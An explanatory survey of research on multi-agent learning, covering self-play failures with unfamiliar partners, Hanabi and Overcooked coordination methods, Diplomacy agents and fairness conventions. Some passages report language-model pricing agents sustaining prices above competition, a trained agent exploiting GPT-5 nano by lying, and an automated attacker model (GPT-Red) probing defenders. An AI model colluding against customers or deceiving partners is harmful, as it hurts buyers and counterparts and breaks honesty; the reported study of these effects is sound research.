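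AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level and outperformed 99.8% of its human opponents, but this result doesn't measure how well a new agent trained only to beat AlphaStar would have done. League training also takes a lot of compute. AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents, with one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three races. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes a smaller league of five agents. Its agents kept improving, but the league's strategies were much less varied and strong than its developers wanted.

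Varied opponents have also helped in training language models. Wallace and colleagues found that early versions of OpenAI's attack model, when trained against a single defender, often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the model to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

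Wallace and colleagues report that the finished attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in a test on scenarios outside its training. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after trying them, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The defended Go programs also did well against attackers they had trained on, but they lost most of their games against new attackers trained by Tseng and colleagues.

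Tseng and colleagues suggest two ways to find more weaknesses in Go programs during training. One is policy-space response oracles, which keeps a pool of strategies and repeatedly adds a best response to a mixture of them. The other is the method behind DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego. This method is designed to approximate an equilibrium directly. Either might discover the cyclic attack without human help, but Tseng and colleagues tested neither. They also suggest letting a program keep learning after release, so that an attacker has no fixed target to train against.

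## Why do self-play agents fail with unfamiliar partners?

KataGo lost to opponents that researchers had trained to beat it. In cooperative games, a self-play agent can fail with the first unfamiliar partner it meets, even though that partner is trying to help. The partner may follow a different convention, so their strategies don't fit together even if both play well. The partner may also make mistakes, or lead the agent into situations that never came up in training. These causes need different remedies, and a single experiment often involves more than one.

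### When a partner's mistake costs the agent

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why self-play has worked so well against people. In both games, the agent chooses left or right, and then the human chooses left or right. The agent assumes the human will choose perfectly.

In the competitive game, the human wants the agent's payoff to be as low as possible. The agent goes right, where it expects the human to hold it to 3, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because that branch contains an outcome worth 8, but the human again makes a mistake and both players get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

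The minimax guarantee protects the agent in the competitive game but not when it relies on a partner. A hunter who goes after a stag alone is unprotected in the same way. In the cooperative game, the agent loses only because the human makes a mistake it did not expect. Conventions play no part, because that game has a single best outcome.

### The Overcooked experiment

To see how much this matters in practice, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The experiment used five kitchens:

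- **Cramped Room** is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- **Asymmetric Advantages** gives each cook a shorter route to different parts of the job.
- **Coordination Ring** is a loop, so the cooks have to travel in compatible directions.
- **Forced Coordination** separates the cooks so that neither can make a soup alone.
- **Counter Circuit** rewards passing onions across a central counter instead of carrying them around it.

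For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and split the recordings in half. They used behaviour cloning to train one model on each half to predict what a person would do in each situation. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human during testing.

The study compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population that played together, agents trained with the cloned human, and the cloned human itself. A "gold standard" agent trained directly with the model used for testing, so its score shows roughly what a well-prepared agent could achieve with that partner.

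The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with themselves. With the human model, they struggled to match even the simple imitation agent, while agents trained with the cloned human did much better. The human model's mistakes explain part of the drop, since even the gold standard scored lower than self-play agents did together. But the self-play agents also scored well below the gold standard, so a better-prepared agent would have earned more with the same partner.

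Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Agents trained with the cloned human did better than the self-play and population agents in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people, unlike the cloned human, can learn an agent's habits and work around them.

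Some of those habits were conventions. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually relied on everyone travelling in one direction for a given part of the job, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, both pots work, but the agents used only the top one. If a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one.

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. The cloned human behaves more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it might help just by exposing the agent to more situations, whether or not it resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because population training had not helped. But they accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and later work has tested that idea.

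### Private conventions

Self-play rewards an agent for understanding its own copies, and any signal works if both copies interpret it the same way. Once a convention works, neither copy can gain by changing it alone, so training provides little incentive to explore others. In a competitive game, by contrast, each player keeps looking for ways to disrupt the other's habits.

Such conventions are easy to see in the card game Hanabi. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees the other's cards but not their own. Together they try to play the cards of five colours in the right order, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can give a hint that points out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. The players lose a life for each wrong play, and the game ends when they have lost three.

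Hints can also carry meanings unrelated to the cards they point out. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe an agent that hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another training run took the same hint to mean that it should play the second card. Either code works if both players use it, but players who use different codes can lose the game.

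Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method called SAD, varying the random starting point and the network size. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. No humans took part and every agent was excellent with its own partner, so human error can't explain the drop.

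### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate their remedy with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the levers that pay 1, since it can count on its copy to choose the same one. Two agents from separate runs have a one-in-nine chance of matching, so they average 0.11. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that strangers can single out.

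Other-Play leads agents to that lever by using the symmetries of a game, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, swapping the colours leaves the rules and possible scores unchanged. Training then works as follows:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries.
2. At the start of each practice game, the program picks a random relabelling for each player, so that one player's red may be the other's blue.
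3. The players learn by ordinary reinforcement learning to score as highly as possible despite the mismatch.

If J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies and φ is a random relabelling, Other-Play maximises

E over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

A code such as "red means discard your first card" is useless here because the partner may see the hint as blue, but a hint that only identifies cards still works. Hu and colleagues prove that two designers who share no labels for a game's actions and situations can do no better than to both use Other-Play.

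Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD and to a version of SAD that also learns to predict whether a card is playable:

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play greatly improved cross-play scores while barely lowering self-play scores. But card prediction alone improved cross-play even more, although it does not change the colours. Hu and colleagues suggest that it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards instead of on codes. Other-Play also allows codes that do not depend on a particular colour. In one Other-Play agent, a hint of any colour meant "play your fifth card".

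In a small test, 20 members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random initialization. Agents from separate runs can therefore share habits that people don't have, so a good cross-play score does not guarantee good play with humans.

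### Fictitious Co-Play

Other-Play requires a designer to know the game's symmetries, and it does not prepare an agent for a clumsy partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, instead train an agent with many partners of different habits and skill. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately, each by self-play. Save a copy of each agent at the start of training, when it has reached half its final score, and at the end.
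2. Freeze these 96 partners, and train a new agent to score as highly as possible with all of them.

Partners from the separate runs follow different conventions, and the earlier copies are less skilled. Because the partners are frozen, the new agent has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in Overcooked, and removed the earlier copies to see how much they contributed. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per game:

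| Test partner | FCP | FCP without earlier copies |
|---|---|---|
| Model of a human | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent acting at random | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Adding earlier, half-trained copies of the practice partners more than doubled the agent's score with the human model, compared with practicing only with fully trained partners from 32 separate runs. This suggests that preparing for unskilled play matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of mistakes. Half-trained partners also have different habits and create unusual situations, and adding them improved scores even with skilled self-play agents.

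In a study with 114 people, FCP agents delivered more soups than agents trained through self-play, within a population, or with a cloned human as a partner. Participants also preferred playing with the FCP agents, which used the two pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Varied practice without any human data beat practice with a model of a person, which supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had doubted. The comparison may somewhat understate the value of human data, because Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and trained the cloned partner on just half of that data.

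### Partners who want something else

All of FCP's training partners try to maximise the game's score, but real people may have other preferences. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) built a kitchen where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away. Onion soup is more efficient, so every FCP training partner learned to make only that. When a partner started a tomato soup, the FCP agent added onions and ruined it.

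Yu and colleagues' method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play, gives some training partners secret rewards for random combinations of events, such as picking up a tomato. It then trains the final agent with a varied selection of these partners. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, this agent averaged 277.9 points, compared with 15.6 for an agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). In games with human partners, whose preferences also varied, the Hidden-Utility agent correctly added tomatoes to a partly made tomato soup 1.41 times on average, while the FCP agent never did.

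A person who dislikes onions may deliberately make tomato soup, even if it lowers the score. The common-interest model misdescribes what that person wants. A developer who treated the behaviour as random error would miss a pattern that the agent could use to help.

### Training in many kitchens

FCP agents adapt to new partners, but they may still depend on the exact kitchen they trained in. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a simple game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn a reward when they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents learn a fixed rule, such as red goes up and blue goes down, which fails if the partner learned the opposite. An FCP agent can learn to take whichever square its partner leaves free, but it fails when the squares move.

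Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), a method from Jha and colleagues, keeps ordinary self-play but changes the environment instead of the partner. In the grid game, it moves the agents' starting points and the green squares before each practice game. With new partners on a layout it had not trained on, a CEC agent scored 0.931, while an agent that responded perfectly to its partner would score 0.955.

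For Overcooked, CEC uses a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. An agent can't rely on a rule like "always use the top pot" because the pots are in different places in different kitchens. The experiments compared CEC with ordinary self-play, FCP and E3T, which adds randomness to the training partner and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions. The other methods trained a separate agent for each of the five standard kitchens, while CEC trained without seeing those exact kitchens.

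The CEC agents did better than all the others in cross-play on the five standard kitchens. On 100 newly generated kitchens, FCP and E3T scored zero every time, but these agents had never learned to cook outside one room, so their scores show a failure to generalise and are weak evidence about conventions or how the agents treat a partner. The results on the standard kitchens are more relevant because the other agents had practised there. However, Jha and colleagues' generator starts from the wall plans of those five kitchens, then rotates them at random and rearranges or adds equipment, so the test kitchens were less new to CEC than they might seem.

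In a study with 80 people on two of the standard kitchens, CEC agents scored higher than FCP agents but lower than E3T agents. People still rated the CEC agents better as partners and collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that keeping out of a partner's way is a general habit that helps in many kitchens, even if it sometimes lowers the score. Training the agents for another 100 million steps in one kitchen improved their cross-play on the standard kitchens but made them worse in new ones.

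CEC shows that self-play can produce agents that work with unfamiliar partners if no single routine succeeds throughout training. This condition does not remove the problem of multiple equilibria in general. Two separately trained agents could still learn opposite rules for a choice that is equally arbitrary in every kitchen, such as which side of a corridor to pass on.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

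Overcooked and Hanabi players share a single score, but in the board game Diplomacy, players need allies they also hope to beat. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. In a draw, each player's share of the score is proportional to the square of the number of centres it holds. The seven scores always add up to the same total, but two players can gain together at the expense of the rest.

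Researchers often use the "no-press" version of Diplomacy, in which players cannot send messages. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack only if its order exactly matches that attack. Two players who both want an alliance can therefore fail to coordinate because each expects the other to lead, or because they choose different targets.

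Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained agents called DORA by self-play without any human games. They also trained one for a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the same map and nearly all the same rules. That agent played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It won 87% of the available points, or 78% after a correction for luck. (It was still exploitable, like KataGo. An agent trained specifically to beat it won 90.5% of the time.)

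In the seven-player game, they put one agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as the others would score about 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The "human-based" agent in the table also started from human games but then improved through self-play:

| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
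| DORA, run 1 | DORA, run 2 | 7.5% |
| DORA, run 2 | DORA, run 1 | 3.2% |
| Human-based | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-based | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-based | 2.2% |

DORA did badly among human-based agents, and those agents did about as badly among DORAs, so a ranking by skill can't explain the results. Even DORAs from two separate runs of the same training method did badly with each other. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that self-play probably reached different equilibria, each with its own way of forming alliances.

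Poor generalisation could also contribute, because unfamiliar players create unfamiliar positions. But DORA easily beat strangers in the two-player game, where they also created unfamiliar positions. The cause matters to developers because more training and larger networks may improve generalisation, but even a perfect equilibrium strategy can fail among players who follow a different equilibrium.

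### Staying close to human play

Starting from human games doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps human habits, since self-play can gradually replace them. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore penalised their agents throughout training for departing from human play. They first trained a model τ to imitate people. During planning, each player i then maximises

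expected payoff − λ × D(πᵢ, τᵢ)

where πᵢ is the player's strategy and D measures how far it departs from the human model (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence). A high λ keeps a player close to human habits, and a low λ lets it pursue a higher payoff.

The agent Diplodocus models players as having a range of λ values, because some people follow habit more closely than others. It predicts roughly human behavior from the other players, but chooses its own moves with a low λ to find strong replies.

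The agents played 200 games, each with one agent and six people who did not know which player was the agent. In all, 62 people took part. The best-response agent in the table trained against the imitation model alone:

| Agent | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger pull towards human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker pull | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to the imitation model | 23% | 6 |
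| DORA | 13% | 32 |

DORA scored slightly below an equal share of 14.3%, even though its self-play method had beaten top players one-on-one. Both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice as much. Each agent played only 50 games, with a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the results don't show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or clearly better than the best-response agent.

Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all of them chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. Human data helped partly because the agent could learn from it which equilibrium people were playing, which it could not have learned from more self-play.

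### Agents with different standards of fairness

Following human habits works best when people have settled on a convention. In some games, players agree that they should cooperate but disagree about how to share the gains. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study this problem in a game about two people who want to go to a concert together:

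| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. A coin toss that both players can see would give average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, another common standard. All three arrangements are efficient, and each follows a reasonable principle.

Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, trained agents to play this game repeatedly. They gave each agent a standard of fairness and had it learn to cooperate by that standard. The agent could also punish a partner who cheated. Some agents aimed for the highest total payoff, and others also tried to avoid unequal payoffs. The average payoffs per round were:

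| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both seek the highest total, separate training runs | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Both avoid inequality, separate training runs | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The mixed pair never attended the same concert. They failed only because their ways of cooperating were incompatible. Each had learned to cooperate well with agents of its own kind, and neither made a mistake by its own standard or met a situation it could not handle.

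Agents can also pick up incompatible standards by accident. No one specified a standard for agents trained with LOLA, a method in which each agent takes account of how its moves affect the other's learning. Partners from the same run averaged 2.69 and 1.34, but partners from separate runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70. LOLA agents from separate runs did cooperate without trouble in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious fair outcome, so a developer who tested agents only in that game would miss the problem.

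In a more complex coin-collecting game, some agents even punished partners for following a different standard of fairness, because they mistook it for cheating. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues therefore propose agents that each accept a list of standards. If such an agent sees its partner following another standard on the list, it picks again from the list, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards. This greatly improved cooperation when the two agents' lists overlapped.

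Flexibility has a price, however. In a variant tested by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, agents announce which standards they accept before they play. If the lists overlap, the agents choose at random from the standards they share. If not, each follows its own preference, and both get nothing:

| | Player 2 accepts only highest total | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts either |
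|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts only highest total** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accepts only equality** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If player 2 accepts either standard, player 1 can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting on the highest total. If player 1 accepts either, player 2 can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by insisting on equality. If both insist, they get nothing, as in the game of chicken when neither driver swerves. In the lever game, an agent loses nothing by being flexible, because the players don't care which of the best levers they choose as long as they match. Here the players prefer different standards, so an agent that adapts to every partner will give way to any partner that won't adapt.

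## How do trained agents behave when interests partly conflict?

The agents in the previous section mostly failed to cooperate when people wanted them to. Algorithms that set prices can instead learn to cooperate with each other at their customers' expense.

### Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two firms sell similar but not identical products. Each unit costs 1 to make. In a single round of competition, the equilibrium price is about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. In each of many rounds, the firms simultaneously choose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level.

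Each firm uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s, where the situation is the pair of prices from the round before. There are 225 such pairs and 15 prices, so the table has 3,375 entries. After each round, the firm updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation]

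Here α is the speed of learning, and δ, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. A firm usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random price, less and less often over time. Nobody tells the algorithms to cooperate, and they can communicate only through prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (competition) to 100% (monopoly). With two firms, profits were between 70% and 90%, depending on the learning settings. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, profits were 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

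High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the algorithms might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in response, and prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm dropped its price by about 13% whether the first cut was large or small. This punishment made price cuts unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The algorithms never learned the grim trigger, a strategy that punishes a price cut forever. While both were still trying random prices, one of them would soon have set it off and trapped both in a price war.

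The collusion also mostly disappeared when theory predicts it should. With δ at 0.35, so that future profits counted for little, the firms reached only 16% on the profit scale. Firms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, also stayed close to the competitive outcome. These results agree with the folk theorem on repeated games. They also indicate which of the many possible equilibria a pair of simple learners tends to find, which the theorem leaves open.

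The main weakness of the result is that the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle with typical settings. A firm that changed its price once an hour would take almost a century to get there, although prices start to rise much earlier.

### Language models as sellers

Language models already have general knowledge and need far less practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small, apparently harmless changes to the prompt's wording had a large effect on prices, partly because of the agents' concern about starting a price war.

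Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tried a market in which high prices should be harder to maintain. The two products are identical, so the cheaper seller gets every customer, and equilibrium prices in a single round are close to cost. Most ordinary learning algorithms did end up there. Of 21 pairings that excluded an algorithm called UCB, 20 reached the competitive range within ten million rounds. (Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum, so even simple learners do not always compete.)

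The language models' behavior depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. In one version, the model received the full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices, and set a price every round. Two such agents kept prices high. In another, the model received only a summary of how its own prices had performed, and every 25 rounds it output probabilities that a program used to draw its prices. Two such agents soon drove prices down to near cost.

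Bichler and colleagues changed these features one at a time in a market with differentiated products. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered them much more, though results varied widely between runs. That makes sense if collusion depends on noticing and responding to what the other seller does. The first kind of agent wrote about its rival in 94% of its notes, for example about avoiding a price war, compared with 34% for the second kind. Such notes may not reflect what produces a model's choices, but here they are consistent with the prices.

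The first kind of agent was also good at leading a predictable rival to higher prices. It faced a simple program that raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round the agent matched the program's price, so both kept selling, and by round 21 both were charging the maximum. A fast-learning rival that could see the agent's prices instead charged slightly less and took 71% of the profit, until the agent stopped charging high prices after about 200 rounds.

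Collusion of this sort is easy to weaken but harder to prevent by instruction. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two equally patient agents sustained high prices and that differences between agents made this harder, although pairing a larger model with a smaller one was not enough. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Changing the game itself was more effective. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' payoffs brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding another seller worked best.

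### Ordinary reinforcement learning makes models greedy

Language models trained on social dilemmas usually learn not to cooperate, unlike pricing algorithms that learn to collude with their rivals. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by self-play on three repeated games, rewarding each player only for its own payoff. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B to make the models less likely to recognise it. In the other two, players divide items that they value differently.

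The most demanding game is Trust-and-Split. In each round, both players privately receive rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. They exchange one message each, then secretly state how many of the ten coins they want. If both ask for all ten, they get five each, worth 50 to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other. If the player with the losing hand asks for none, the other gets all ten, worth 100. Two players who always give up the coins when they have the losing hand average 50 each per round, while two who always ask for all ten average 27.5.

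Every model became greedy in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

The models learned to defect even though none of these games was zero-sum and the payoffs left plenty of room for cooperation. They did so because each update treated the partner's behaviour as fixed, and taking more always increases an agent's reward when its partner's behaviour won't change. Agents can therefore learn to be uncooperative without a zero-sum reward.

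Piche and colleagues also tried rewarding both players for the sum of their payoffs, which turns the dilemma into a common-interest game. These agents cooperated perfectly with each other, but greedy agents took everything from them. A commercial model was vulnerable too. An agent trained against a fixed copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano learned to exploit it after about 150 training steps, sometimes by lying about which hand beats which. (The researchers ran this test only once because of its cost.)

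### A learning rule that rewards reciprocity

To get agents that cooperate without being easy victims, Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which it turned out better than average for the agent. Call this A₁ for the agent and A₂ for its partner. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage in round t with

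A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [discounted sum of A₁ over earlier rounds]

where γ discounts rounds that are further apart and β sets the strength of the new term. The sum in brackets is positive if the game has gone well for the agent so far and negative if it has gone badly. When it is positive, the agent learns to do things that help its partner, and when it is negative, things that hurt.

Suppose cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and βγ is 0.45, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiments. If the sum over earlier rounds is 2, cooperating gets a weight of −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, so training makes it more likely. If the sum is −2, the weight is −3.7 and training makes it less likely. The ordinary rule would give a weight of −1 in both cases, making cooperation less likely whatever the partner had done.

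The rule in Advantage Alignment comes from assuming that the partner favours actions that bring it a higher long-run payoff. If an agent repays good treatment, the partner gains more by treating the agent well and so is more likely to do it. In half of the training games, the agent played against saved earlier versions of itself, to stop it from getting stuck in mutual defection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. In the item-division game without messages, they earned about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation, and a single defection could make them defect from then on. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with each other and with the agents trained on the sum of payoffs, but almost always defected against greedy agents.

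Only six of eight training runs reached high joint payoffs. Piche and colleagues then froze those six agents and trained new ones to maximize their own payoffs against them, as researchers had done with KataGo. The new agents learned to cooperate because no other behavior gave them a higher payoff. This result is encouraging, but the test excluded the two failed runs, and several attackers trained against Go programs also looked weak until a later one succeeded.

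### Lessons that carry over, and lessons that should not

An agent can also learn from one game that cooperation is hopeless and apply this to another game where it isn't. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) put language models through a series of games in which defection is the equilibrium, starting with very short prisoner's dilemmas. In the last game, which has ten rounds, four players contribute to a shared pot that is multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally, and players can pay to punish each other. Agents that had gone through the whole series averaged 153.6 tokens in this game, 27.4% less than the 211.7 averaged by agents that went straight to it.

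The models' parameters never changed, so this was not training in the usual sense. After each game, another model, Claude Opus 4.1, summarized the strategic lessons, and the researchers put the summary in the players' prompts for the next game. When they replaced the summaries with neutral remarks such as "Consider your options carefully", the same series of games led to an average of 251.1 tokens, more than with no series at all. The content of the lessons therefore caused the damage. In the original series, 62% of the agents' written explanations carried over the expectation that others would defect, compared with less than 5% with the neutral remarks.

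The result shows that a model can overgeneralise from games where defection is rational, at least when someone states the lesson explicitly. It doesn't establish whether updating a model's parameters on such games would have the same effect.

### One negotiation with three sets of payoffs

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) come closest to a direct comparison in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. They trained a model on the same negotiation with cooperative, mixed and strictly competitive payoffs. Two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, which total at most 10 points. They exchange messages, then each secretly submits the share it wants. If the two shares do not add up to exactly the items available, both get nothing.

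If X is the value of a player's own items and Y is the value of the other player's, the first player's reward is

X + λY

When λ = 0, each player is rewarded only for its own items, and the game is mixed-motive. When λ = 1, both players are rewarded for the total, and the game is common-interest. When λ = −1, each player's reward is its lead over the other, and the game is zero-sum.

Liao and colleagues started with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time but that outsiders could fine-tune. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games with a copy of itself. The researchers kept the conversations that led to above-average rewards and trained the model to imitate them. They then had people play with the models from the first two versions, in a study with 1,175 conversations. The table gives average scores before training and at their best:

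| Payoffs | With a copy of itself | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed (λ = 0) | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 → 12.1 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Strictly competitive (λ = −1) | always 0 on average | no full study |

Scores in the cooperative row are higher partly because they count both players' items, but self-play clearly helped in both general-sum versions, and most of the gain remained with human partners. In Hanabi and Overcooked, by contrast, self-play agents did badly with unfamiliar partners. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds were too few for the model to develop habits that work only with itself, or that a model trained on text by many people already resembles a varied population of partners.

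The model learned the fairly basic skills of following the rules and closing a deal, but there is little sign that it became a better negotiator. Before training, it often invented items, contradicted itself or submitted shares that did not fit together. After ten rounds, the percentage of games with people that ended in a deal had risen from 13% to 77% with mixed payoffs and from 33% to 64% with cooperative ones. In the mixed-payoff games with people that did end in a deal, scores did not improve over the course of training.

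After training on the strictly competitive version, the model reached more deals with copies of itself but did no better against GPT-4, a stronger model, and in preliminary tests about 95% of its games with people ended without a deal. Liao and colleagues traced these failures to the model's learned habit of submitting the share the other player should get instead of its own. When two copies both do this, their shares still add up correctly, but when a person submits their own share, the shares don't match. This private convention is like the hint codes in Hanabi, but it arose in a zero-sum game.

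The payoffs in the zero-sum version discourage agreement. If a deal gives one player a lead of 3, the other gets −3 and would have done better to refuse and get 0. Two skilled players would agree only on deals that leave them exactly level. Good play should therefore produce few agreements, so the 95% is not proof that zero-sum training makes a model unwilling to compromise, and it is weak evidence of how the model would act if a deal could help both sides. Liao and colleagues did not test the competitively trained model on the other two sets of payoffs.

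### How cooperative are current models?

Two benchmarks from 2026 measure how models behave in such games without any special training. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, wrote 1,535 short scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks and gave each the payoffs of a standard game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. The same model plays both sides, once, without communicating. Across 15 models, the two choices produced the best total outcome in 61% of scenarios. The table shows five of the models:

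| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of 15 models | 47% | 77% | 57% | 61% |

The stag hunt results are perhaps the most surprising, because the best outcome in that game is also an equilibrium. A model that fails to reach it is playing cautiously rather than greedily, much like an agent following its maximin strategy.

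*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much less cooperation. It tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, and nearly all the models defected almost every time. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

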